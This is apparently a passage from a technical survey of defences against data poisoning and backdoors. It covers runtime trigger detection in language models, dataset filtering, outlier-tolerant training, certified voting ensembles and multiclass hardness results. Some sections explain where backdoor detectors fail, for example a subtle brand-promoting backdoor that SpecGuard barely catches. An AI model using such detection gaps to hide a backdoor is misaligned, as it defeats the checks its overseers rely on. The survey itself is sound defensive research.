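Checks at the time of use can help an operator who has no access to the training data, for example because someone else trained the model. Their cost depends on how many people use the model, so it continues even if the training data never change.

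One of the more expensive checks comes from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on a new input rises and falls. If the model handles that input normally, its loss should move in step with the loss on trusted examples. If a trigger is at work, the movements should match less well. On an H100, a faster data-centre GPU, the times were:

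| Model | Check | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Functional attribution | 26 seconds |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Functional attribution | 12 seconds |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Checks on the model's internal features | about 0.1 seconds |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | Functional attribution | 0.12 seconds |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | STRIP, which blends the input with clean images | 0.003 seconds |

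If each query takes 26 seconds, checking a million queries a day would occupy about 300 H100s around the clock. The 26 seconds is an average over 939 inputs, with the time spent changing the parameters spread across all of them. A query checked alone would take longer, unless the operator had stored the altered versions of the model.

Keenan and colleagues suggest starting with a check that needs little compute and sending only suspicious queries to the one that needs more. If the first check forwarded 1% of a million daily queries, the second would need about three H100s. They also found that about 250 parameter changes worked nearly as well as 2,000 on one image model, which would reduce the time per image from 0.12 seconds to about 0.015. They did not report the same test for language models.

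Services that use speculative decoding, as many already do, can check queries with almost no extra computation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the acceptance rate as a warning sign. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the main model, a clean draft model does not predict the attacker's response, so the main model rejects more of its proposals. The service makes these decisions anyway, so the check only has to count them. Another method, CleanGen, was slightly more accurate on two of the four attacks and much the same on a third, but it needs an extra pass through a reference model for each query.

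The saving applies only to services that already use speculative decoding. At thresholds that caught 95% of triggered queries, *SpecGuard* also flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. An operator handling a million clean queries a day would have to refuse, review or send to another model 33,000 to 97,000 of them. The check was also barely better than chance (AUROC 0.57) when the backdoor subtly promoted a brand in otherwise normal answers.

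### Does the cost ever end?

For a model trained once on a fixed dataset, the planned cost of screening ends. The complaint that screening has to continue is right for a model that keeps learning from new data, but the added cost depends on the method. If the defender stores the encoder's features, a year of screening in the weekly example takes well under 1% of the computing the owner already uses for training. A filter that needs another full training run each time roughly doubles the computing bill. The cost of outlier-tolerant training also recurs, because the owner has to apply it again at every retraining.

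One screening of a dataset can serve several models. Dey and Islam computed features once per encoder and reused them for every attack and score they tested on that encoder. If ten teams train similar models on the same data and share an encoder pass that takes 8.2% of the compute of one training run, the pass adds less than 1% to each team's compute. A company that fine-tunes many models on different private datasets has to screen each dataset separately.

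New attacks can force a defender to screen old data again. If the stored features reveal the new kind of poison, rescoring them takes seconds or minutes. Otherwise, the defender has to pass all the old data through a different encoder, which would take about 8 GPU-hours in the weekly example. Some triggers show up only in a model trained on the suspect data, and finding one would take another 100 GPU-hours.

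After finding poison in old data, the defender still has to remove its effect from the model. The owner of the weekly model can delete the examples and wait for the next scheduled run, which adds no training cost but leaves the model exposed for up to a week. If the owner of a large model planned to train it only once, there is no next run, and retraining from scratch would usually cost far more than the screening that found the poison.

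## Training methods that tolerate outliers

A defender can also accept that some training examples are corrupt and limit how far they pull the model. Training looks for the parameters at which the average loss is lowest. At that point the gradients of the examples cancel out, so each gradient acts as a pull that the others balance. Take linear regression, where a model with parameters w predicts w · x for an example with features x and true value y. The gradient of the loss ½(w · x − y)² is

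(w · x − y) x

If an example has features (3, 0) and the model overestimates its value by 2, its gradient is (6, 0). An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't move the model's parameters.

An old method from statistics limits how much any single example can influence the model. This helps against isolated errors but less against an attacker, because a hundred examples that each shift the model slightly in the same direction can together shift it as far as one extreme example. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) report that outliers which work together often end up with a lower loss than the real data, so a cap on large losses has little effect on them.

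### How Sever works

Sever looks for pulls that line up. It can be added to any training procedure that provides a gradient for each example:

1. Train the model as usual on all the examples still in the set.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared position along v, τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
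5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and go back to step 1. Stop when the scores are small enough.

The calculation is the same as for spectral signatures, with gradients in place of features.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) explains why corrupt points stand out in such a calculation. Suppose a share ε of the examples is corrupt and moves the average gradient by a distance δ. The corrupt gradients must lie about δ/ε from the clean ones on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. For example, if 1% of the examples are corrupt and move the average by 0.1, their gradients must lie about 10 away and add about 1 to the variance. An attacker can reduce this extra variance only by moving the model less or corrupting more examples.

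In the version with a guarantee, step 5 picks a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every example that scores at or above it. An example with half the highest score therefore has a 50% chance of removal. When the corrupt examples account for most of the total score, this removes more corrupt examples than clean ones on average.

### What Sever guarantees

The theorem allows the attacker to inspect the clean data and replace any share ε of it, which is more than Steinhardt and colleagues allowed. It assumes that the variance of the clean examples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's parameters, and that their average gradient is close to the average over all possible clean data.

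Sever then returns, with a probability of at least 90%, a model at which the true average loss is almost flat. The remaining slope is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error left by the training procedure. If the loss is bowl-shaped, as in linear regression, an almost flat point is also close to the best model. A neural network's loss can be flat at a poor model, so the theorem guarantees much less for neural networks.

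Sever's bound does not grow with the number of features. The share of corrupt data that simpler outlier-removal methods can tolerate shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Sever's bound does grow with the square root of the poison rate, so four times as much poison doubles it.

The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so it does not give defenders a number they could use. It also requires the number of examples to grow roughly in proportion to d/ε, and the spam dataset that Diakonikolas and colleagues used for testing had fewer emails than features. Their experiments used a simpler procedure than the one the theorem covers, removing a fixed share of the examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, so the evidence that Sever works on real data comes from the tests.

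### Sever on spam and drug data

In the spam test, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort emails into two classes, using 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron with 5,116 features each. They tried 96 settings of an attack that Koh and colleagues had designed to get past common filters. They compared Sever with six alternatives, including no defence and filters that score examples by their loss, the size of their gradient or their distance from the average.

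With outliers equal to 1% of the clean data, Sever's error was 7.3% under the worst attack, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% for training on clean data alone. Sever prevented much of the damage, but the attack still more than doubled the error. No single attack defeated all the alternatives, so a defender who knew which attack to expect might have done well with a simpler filter.

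With 3% outliers, Sever's error rose to 13.5% because of six attacks in which some outliers masked others. The first model classified the masked outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever kept them. They began to do harm, and to show up in the scores, only after Sever had removed the other outliers. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

The drug test was a regression problem, so it had no classes. The model had to predict the activity of compounds from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples. The attackers' examples pushed it towards predicting the same value for every compound. With 10% corruption, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. Several filters did worse than no defence because they deleted mostly good data.

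In both tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues based the number of deletions on the true number of outliers, which a real defender would have to guess. They also note that Sever can be misled when clean data vary widely in some direction, a weakness it shares with spectral signatures.

### Fitting only the examples with the lowest loss

Trimmed loss is an older idea from statistics. The defender chooses a share α of the examples to fit, and looks for the parameters θ and the set S of that size which together give the lowest total loss:

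min over θ and S of Σ_{i ∈ S} loss_i(θ), with |S| = αn

Finding the exact best set of examples to keep is impractical even for linear regression, because the number of possible sets is enormous. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) instead train a model, keep the αn examples with the lowest loss, retrain on those, and repeat. They choose from the whole dataset each round, so an example dropped in one round can return in the next.

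In the earlier class-average example, 95 clean points lie near 0 and five poisons lie at 4, so the poisons have by far the largest losses. Keeping only the 95% of points that fit best removes all five poisons at once, and the average returns almost to 0.

The method relies on models learning clean examples before bad ones. Shen and Sanghavi observed this pattern early in training on several kinds of bad data. They also proved that, for linear models with enough clean data, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters until a small error remains. More data does not remove that error. The proof assumes that the inputs are untouched and only the outputs, such as labels, are corrupted.

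The main tests used CIFAR-10. In the table, errors are "systematic" when all the mislabelled images of one class have the same wrong label. Such errors mislead a model more than random ones do.

| Labels that are correct | Type of error | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with trimmed loss | Accuracy with only the clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
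| 80% | Systematic | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 50% | Random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 90% | Random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

These runs kept five percentage points fewer examples than were clean, so they too depended on knowing the poison rate. Trimming can reduce accuracy when the estimate is further off. On a small set of handwritten digits with only 30% correct labels, trimming raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.5% when the kept share was five points too low, but lowered it to 68.0% when the share was 15 points too low.

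Shen and Sanghavi also tested backdoors in which marked images made up 5% of one class. The defence ran four shortened rounds of training and one full round, keeping 98% of the data. Attack success fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The defence worked poorly when they trained every round to the end.

### When the poison has the lowest loss

Later work on backdoors found the opposite. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reports that networks usually learn backdoor examples more easily than clean ones, and its coreset method relies on this. In its test with a pattern blended into 10% of CIFAR-10's images, most of the examples with the lowest loss were poisoned, so trimming the examples with the highest loss would keep them.

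Their own method, HARVEY, exploits this by training a model on the half of the data with the lowest loss and making it unlearn the other half. The model becomes better at the backdoor and worse at everything else. After several rounds, the examples it still fits well are mostly poison, and HARVEY discards them. In tests on datasets that included Tiny ImageNet, HARVEY kept the success rates of six attacks below 2%.

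The two results probably differ because of how much poison each experiment used and when each measured the loss. Shen and Sanghavi had about 250 marked images and measured the loss early in training. Zhao and Wressnegger had 5,000, so the trigger appeared about 20 times as often and the network could learn it sooner. A defender who does not know the poison rate cannot tell from the losses alone whether to remove the images with the highest losses or the lowest.

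Diakonikolas and colleagues found a similar failure in attacks that use no trigger. On artificial two-class data, outliers equal to 1.5% of the clean set raised a loss-based filter's error above 30%, while Sever's error never exceeded 9.1% in the attacks they tried with up to 3% outliers.

### Partition-and-vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) keeps all the training data and splits it into k separate parts. It trains one model on each part and returns the class with the most votes. A poisoned example lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

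This holds only if the part an example goes into doesn't depend on the other examples. If the defender assigned examples to parts in turn, an attacker could insert one near the start and shift every later example into a different part. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each example by its own content. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort each part and fix the random seed before training, so that a model whose part has not changed always gives the same answer.

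The votes then yield a certificate. Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′. The result cannot change if the attacker adds or removes at most

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max_{c′ ≠ c} (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

examples. The half-brackets mean rounding down, and the term 1[c′ < c] adds one vote to any class with a lower number than the winner, because such a class wins ties.

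Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 100. Each example an attacker adds or removes can move at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. 25 such changes could therefore tie the vote at 125 each. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the result survives 25 changes if that class is the leader and 24 if it is the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data. The result therefore survives 12 altered examples in either case.

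The formula also applies to data that an attacker has already poisoned. If models trained on the poisoned set vote 150 to 100, removing up to 24 poisoned examples could not change the answer, so an attacker who added 24 or fewer did not cause it. The certificate shows only that the poison made no difference to the answer, which may still be wrong.

The formula works for any number of classes, and wrong votes do less harm when they are spread across many classes. If 120 of the 250 models choose one class, 40 choose another and every other class gets fewer than 40 votes, the leading class has less than half the votes, but the prediction still withstands at least 39 poisoned examples.

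### How much poison the vote survives

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image collections. They also tested a variant for attackers who can change only labels. In this variant, the models share features learned from all the images without using labels, and each model then learns from the labels in its own part. The table gives the attack size at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and certified.

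| Dataset | Classes | Models | What the attacker can do | Changes survived | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3,000 | Add or remove images | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | Add or remove images | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | Add or remove images | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 50 | Add or remove images | 20 | 89.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3,000 | Flip labels | 645 | 93.9% |
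| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | Flip labels | 392 | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 400 | Flip labels | 176 | 95.8% |

Against general poisoning on CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only nine images, or 0.02% of the training set, while attacks in the literature often poison 1%. Accuracy was also about 20 points below that of an ordinary network. However, certificates are based on the worst possible attack, and real attacks may need many more poisons to succeed. Levine and Feizi also let the attacker choose a new set of poisons for each test image, although a real attacker has to use one set for all of them.

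More models make a larger certificate possible, since k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, but each model then has less training data. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 200 images and, on average, classifies only 35% of test images correctly. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest choosing the number of models by a rule of thumb, dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If 1,000 examples are enough and the defender has 50,000, about 50 models can vote without much loss of accuracy.

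The label-flipping results are better because shared features let each model learn from few labels. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests improving partition-and-vote by using models that need fewer examples. If the conjecture holds, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as any method could.

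Other work has changed how the training data is split among the models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a pattern chosen to guarantee predictions against more poisoned examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the splitting method to networks of linked items by putting each link or label in exactly one part.

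### Fewer models, stronger certificates

The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand, then find the smallest set of flips that would change the overall result.

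Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the leader wins ties. The original certificate guarantees the result against up to two flips. If changing any one model's vote takes 30 flips, the attacker needs 90 flips to change the three votes required, so the result is guaranteed against up to 89.

On CIFAR-10, a vote among ten models certified against this kind of attack withstood 219 flips for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000. On handwritten digits, 12 models withstood 356 flips and 1,200 models withstood 82. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had better certificates than any vote, so splitting the data may not help when the models are already robust.

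The method covers only flipped labels, and its certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyse. For networks of ordinary width, the certificates are approximations that improve as the network gets wider.

### Where filtering ends and tolerance begins

Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Cinà and colleagues list Sever and partition-and-vote under robust training, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups both with trimmed loss as defences that act during training. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes Sever's gradient analysis as a way to identify and remove malicious examples, which would make Sever a filter.

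Sever and trimmed loss discard data. Like spectral signatures, they score examples with a model trained on the suspect set, need a removal budget and lose clean examples. Müller and colleagues' filter, which repeatedly deletes examples with improbable labels and retrains, is very close to trimmed loss. Sever differs from spectral signatures mainly in its aim. Its theorem is about the final model, and allows some poison to remain as long as the poison's combined influence is small.

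Partition-and-vote keeps every example, so it needs no removal budget and doesn't filter out rare examples. But it doesn't identify suspicious examples, and the poison remains in the dataset for the next team that uses it.

A defender can combine filtering with voting, but filtering the whole dataset before splitting it can weaken the certificate. If the filter compares examples with each other, one poisoned example can change which examples it deletes from many parts, and so affect many votes. Filtering each part separately avoids this, as does filtering by a fixed rule that uses only each example's own content.

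### What these methods cost to run

Sever trains the model once before each round of removal and once at the end, so the two rounds in the spam test took three runs. Dey and Islam measured 1.08 runs for filtering with a frozen encoder and 2.00 for SPECTRE. The model in the previous section takes 100 GPU-hours to train and is retrained every week, so two extra runs each time would add 10,400 GPU-hours a year.

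Sever also has to compute a gradient for every example. This is easy for a linear model, but for a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the gradients would contain 50 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A defender could reduce this by using only the last layer's gradients, but might miss effects elsewhere in the network.

In the backdoor test, trimmed loss took the equivalent of one to five full training runs, depending on the length of its four shortened rounds. For label errors on CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi used eight rounds, four of them full length, though each round trained on only part of the data.

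Partition-and-vote need not add to training time, because each example goes to only one model, but starting many small runs does take time. By Levine and Feizi's figures for CIFAR-10, training on one GPU takes about 75 minutes for 50 models and five hours for 1,000. The models can train in parallel.

Most of the computation comes after training, because every query has to pass through all k models. Wang and Feizi reduced it by making the models narrower. The computation in most networks grows with the square of their width, so dividing the width by √k should keep the total about the same as for one full-width network. They tested this on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million small images. A single network took 5.3 hours to train, and 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. Classifying 50,000 images took 14 seconds with the single network and 78 seconds with the 16. The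 saving was incomplete because the last layer, which has one output per class, shrinks more slowly than the others.

For a service with many users, the time lost by answering every query almost six times as slowly could easily exceed the hours saved in training. A filter does not slow down queries.

When the training data is split among separate models, a poisoned example found after training has affected only one of them, so the defender can delete the example and retrain that model alone. With 250 models that together take 100 GPU-hours to train, retraining one would take about 0.4 GPU-hours.

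## From two classes to many

One complaint about outlier-tolerant learning is that it works only for binary classification. Readers can check this by looking at the data researchers used to test it. The table lists the main defences described so far and includes filters for comparison.

| Defence | Year | Type | Main test data | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues: sphere and slab rules | 2017 | Filter, with certificate | Handwritten 1s and 7s, dogs and fish, Enron spam, IMDB film reviews | 2 |
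| Paudice and colleagues: outlier detection with trusted examples | 2018 | Filter | Spambase, handwritten 1s and 7s | 2 |
| Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu: relabelling by neighbours | 2018 | Label correction | Tumour records, digits, emails | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues: activation clustering | 2018 | Filter | Handwritten digits; film reviews | 10; 2 |
| Tran and colleagues: spectral signatures | 2018 | Filter | CIFAR-10 | 10 |
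| Shen and Sanghavi: trimmed loss | 2018 | Outlier-tolerant | CIFAR-10 | 10 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues: Sever | 2019 | Outlier-tolerant | Artificial data, Enron spam; artificial data, drug activity | 2; regression |
| Levine and Feizi: partition-and-vote | 2020 | Outlier-tolerant, with certificate | Handwritten digits, CIFAR-10; traffic signs | 10; 43 |
| Hayase and colleagues: SPECTRE | 2021 | Filter | CIFAR-10 | 10 |
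| Yang and colleagues: isolated gradients | 2022 | Filter | CIFAR-10 | 10 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger: coreset selection | 2026 | Filter | CIFAR-10; traffic signs; Tiny ImageNet | 10; 43; 200 |
| *SAGE* | 2026 | Filter | CIFAR-10; Tiny ImageNet | 10; 200 |
| Dey and Islam: prototype margin | 2026 | Filter | CIFAR-10 | 10 |

Robust methods have been tested on more than two classes since at least 2018, when Shen and Sanghavi tested trimmed loss on ten. Levine and Feizi used up to 43 classes, and Wang and Feizi later trained a voting ensemble on 1,000. Of the outlier-tolerant methods in the table, only Sever was never tested on more than two classes, and half of its tests were regression tasks, which have no classes. Several early filters were also tested on only two classes.

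The number of classes used to test a defence depends more on the model than on the type of defence. Steinhardt, Paudice, Diakonikolas and their colleagues all trained linear classifiers, mostly on pixels or word counts. Researchers who trained neural networks on images usually kept all the classes in a standard dataset, such as the ten in CIFAR-10.

Ten classes are still few, and the little evidence from datasets with more than 43 classes is mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, coreset selection still worked well, but *SAGE* missed about half the poison.

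### Why researchers tested on two classes

Research on poisoning began with spam filters and anomaly detectors, which have only two classes. Paudice and colleagues observed in 2018 that most work on poisoning had stayed with binary classification, and their own work did too. Researchers also reused one another's data. Both Paudice and Steinhardt used a task from a 2012 paper on attacks, which was to tell 1s from 7s. Koh and colleagues then used all four of Steinhardt's datasets, and the Sever tests used one of them, the Enron emails.

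The mathematics is also simpler with two classes. A linear classifier needs only one list of weights θ and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of θ · x. Its training loss depends on one number, yθ · x, where y is the example's label. This number is large when the model classifies x correctly with high confidence. An attacker can find the most damaging example that a filter would accept by making this number as small as possible. With k classes there are k lists of weights, and the attacker must also choose which class to push towards which other class.

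This makes attacks harder to compute. Koh and colleagues studied support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss described below. They proved that for two classes, an attacker never needs more than two distinct poisoned points, one with each label, repeated as often as needed. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed region for each class, and that the region is convex (without dents or holes). For k classes, they give a corresponding maximum of k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for ten classes.

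The attacker then has to divide the poison among these points. In one of their attacks, Koh and colleagues allowed poison equal to 3% of the clean data and tried all seven ways of splitting it between two points in steps of half a percentage point. With 90 points and the same step size, there are about 870 million ways to split it.

Certificates become harder to compute for a similar reason. When a filter learns its class averages from poisoned data, the certificate must cover every way the poison could move them. Steinhardt and colleagues found a shortcut for two-class support vector machines, where the worst attack needs at most four distinct points. The calculation uses only the inner products between seven vectors (those four points, the two class averages and the model's weights), so it fits in a 7 × 7 matrix however many features the data have.

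### Tested on two classes, or limited to two

A method tested on only two classes may still work on more. The sphere rule measures the distance from an example to its own class average, so it does not depend on how many other classes exist. Paudice and colleagues note that their trusted-data filter also extends to more classes, since it fits a separate outlier detector to each class.

The slab rule needs changing because, with ten classes, each example would have to pass nine slabs, one for each rival class. If each slab wrongly rejected 1% of clean examples, and the errors were independent, nine slabs would reject about 9% of them. With 200 classes, the slabs would reject about 86%, so the defender would have to make each slab much wider, which would let more poison through. The prototype margin avoids this problem.

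Sever's main theorem doesn't involve classes, but Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved a more specific theorem for classification that assumes two labels. This second theorem limits the extra loss to roughly ε^(1/4), where ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupt. With 1% corruption, this is 0.32 before multiplying by unspecified constants.

Steinhardt's certificates could also cover more than two classes. They require finding the feasible example with the highest loss, which a defender can do by checking each possible label in turn. One of Koh and colleagues' attacks uses the same search, and they ran it on all ten handwritten digits. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised test error from 7.5% to 15.2% when the defender filtered by distance from the class average, and to 13.7% when filtering by loss.

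The two-class version of these digits looked much safer. Steinhardt and colleagues certified that poison equal to 5% of the clean data could do little damage to a classifier of 1s and 7s, even if the filter used averages computed from poisoned data. The comparison is not controlled, because telling 1s from 7s is easier, with 0.7% error on clean data, and the experiments used different filter settings. Still, a defence that protects an easy pair may not protect all ten digits, and a two-class test would not reveal that.

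### What more classes change

Suppose 500 of a dataset's 50,000 examples (1%) are poisoned, and all 500 have the same label. The table shows the effect of dividing the clean examples equally among more classes.

| Classes | Pairs of classes to separate | Clean examples per class | Poison as a share of the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 24,750 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 45 | 4,950 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 50.3% |

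With 100 classes, the poison outnumbers the clean examples in the attacked class. A filter that treats the majority of each class as normal would then keep the poison and delete the clean data. Trimming the furthest 20% of the class before computing its average would not help either.

Poison is easier to find when it makes up a larger share of a class, up to a point. The guarantee for spectral signatures requires the average features of poisoned and clean examples to be about 17 standard deviations apart when 2% of the class is poisoned, and about 8 when 9.2% is. The advantage disappears as the share approaches half, because neither group is clearly the outlier.

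Smaller classes also make normal examples harder to describe. With 784 features, as in a small picture of a digit, a covariance matrix has 307,720 distinct entries. A class of 495 examples is too small to determine them all, and in some directions it appears not to vary at all. A method that whitens each class separately, such as SPECTRE, would have to discard most of the features first.

Removal budgets grow as well. In the Sever tests on classification, Diakonikolas and colleagues scored each class separately and chose a budget large enough to catch all the outliers even if they were all in the smaller class. Over all rounds, this came to a share

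ε · n / n_min

of the data, where n is the number of training examples, n_min is the size of the smaller class, and ε is the number of outliers relative to the clean data. With two equal classes and ε = 1%, the defender deletes about 2% of the data. Applying the same formula to ten equal classes gives 10%, and for 100 classes it gives 100%. A defender with many classes therefore needs some way to tell which class the attacker chose.

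### The hinge loss for two classes and for many

The hinge loss penalises a model for wrong answers and for correct ones that are too close to call. For two classes, with labels −1 and +1, it is

ℓ(w; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y w · x)

The loss is zero once y w · x reaches 1. For k classes, the model has a list of weights w_c for each class c, gives each class the score w_c · x, and answers with the highest-scoring class. The loss becomes

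ℓ(w; x, y) = max over y′ of (1[y′ ≠ y] − (w_y · x − w_y′ · x))

Here y is the example's label, y′ runs over all the classes, and 1[y′ ≠ y] is 1 for every class except y. The loss is zero only if the labelled class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least 1. With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, and the formula reduces to the binary one.

Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and −0.5 for "bird". If the label is "cat", the dog term is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the bird term is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the loss is 0.6. Training reduces the loss by adding a multiple of x to the cat weights and subtracting the same multiple from the dog weights, leaving the bird weights unchanged.

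If an attacker relabels the picture "bird", the cat term is 1 − (−0.5 − 2.0) = 3.5 and the loss is more than five times as large. Training then raises the bird weights and lowers the cat weights. Relabelling the picture "dog" would instead move the boundary between cats and dogs. With two classes, a false label can push the boundary only one way, but with k classes the attacker can choose among k − 1 directions for each example. A proof that the model is robust to poisoning has to cover all of them.

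### Random label errors are easy for two labels and hard for three

Going from two labels to three makes a provable difference for one kind of corruption, random classification noise. Labels change by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the true class. This is much milder than poisoning because no attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. The probabilities are listed in a noise matrix H, where H_ij is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j.

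For two labels, researchers have had an efficient algorithm for linear classification since 1998. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the precision required. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) asks whether an efficient algorithm also exists for more labels. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*, gave strong evidence that none does, even for three. (Ilias Diakonikolas is also one of Sever's inventors.)

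Their theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which never access individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over all the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It can use the answer to choose the next function. Many standard methods fit this description, including gradient descent, which needs only the average gradient at each step.

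With two labels, an algorithm of this kind can correct for the noise. If each label y, −1 or +1, flips with probability η, the average of y times any function of x is multiplied by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, every such average is 0.6 times its true value, so the algorithm divides by 0.6 to recover the average it would get from clean labels.

For more labels, the equivalent step is to invert the noise matrix, and some noise matrices have no inverse. Diakonikolas and colleagues give this example:

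| True class | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The correct label is the most likely one in every row, by at least 0.1. But the third row is the average of the other two, so a group of examples that is half class 1 and half class 2 will have labels that are 30% 1s, 30% 2s and 40% 3s, exactly like a group from class 3. The labels alone cannot be used to distinguish the two groups. This cannot happen with two labels as long as the correct one is always more likely, because label 1 is then in the majority in one row and in the minority in the other.

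To recognise class 3, the algorithm therefore has to tell class 1 from class 2, and the proof constructs data in which this is very hard. Classes 1 and 2 alternate in thin stripes along one hidden direction, with class 3 on either side of the striped region. The stripes are so evenly spaced that each class has nearly the same averages as an ordinary bell curve. The data are pure Gaussian noise in every other direction. Unless the algorithm queries the hidden direction, the answers it gets are almost the same as if the labels were unrelated to the inputs. The number of directions it would have to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

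A linear classifier cannot separate stripes, so the proof adds products and powers of the original features as new features. In that larger space, the boundaries between the stripes become linear.

To get close to the lowest possible error, a statistical-query algorithm needs either extremely precise answers or a number of queries that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features. The result is stronger with more labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a problem with 100 labels and about 1% noise on which efficient algorithms of this type can hardly do better than guessing, which is wrong 99% of the time. One class in this problem has almost completely random labels, but examples from it are rare.

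The theorem is about computing time. The number of examples needed grows only modestly with the number of classes, and a learner with unlimited time could use them to find a nearly optimal classifier. The theorem also covers only statistical-query algorithms, although Diakonikolas and colleagues derive similar limits for low-degree polynomial tests, another broad family. It concerns worst-case data, but on CIFAR-10 with half the labels random, trimmed loss still recovered most of the lost accuracy.

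The theorem also does not mean that binary classification is safe from poisoning, because the gap between two labels and three applies to random errors. Earlier work had shown that efficient learning is hard even with two labels if an attacker chooses which labels to change and the inputs can follow any distribution. Efficient algorithms with strong guarantees against an attacker therefore rely on assumptions about the clean data, even in the binary case.

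### Guarantees for Gaussian inputs

A common assumption is that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, with each feature varying independently in a bell curve. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* gives an algorithm that works for any number of classes under this assumption, provided the attacker can change labels but not inputs. The algorithm's error is at most a constant times the error of the best linear classifier on the corrupted data, plus a small amount ε that the user chooses.

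Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma (2026) explain the drawback in *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals*. The number of examples required and the space needed to store the finished classifier both grow exponentially with a power of k/ε. But for two classes, researchers already had algorithms with the same kind of error guarantee and a manageable running time.

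Their first attempt at something faster was the perceptron, one of the oldest learning rules. Whenever the model gives a wrong answer, the perceptron adds the input x to the weights of the correct class and subtracts x from the weights of the class the model chose. Robust algorithms for two classes build on this rule. With many classes, the perceptron can be impractically slow even when every label is correct.

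It fails on a simple example in which an input belongs to class 1 if its first feature is positive, to class 2 if the first is negative and the second positive, and so on. To reproduce this rule, a linear model must weight the first feature far more heavily than the second, the second far more heavily than the third, and so on, so its largest weights must be enormous compared with its smallest. Each correction changes the weights by only a limited amount, so the number of corrections needed grows faster than any fixed power of k.

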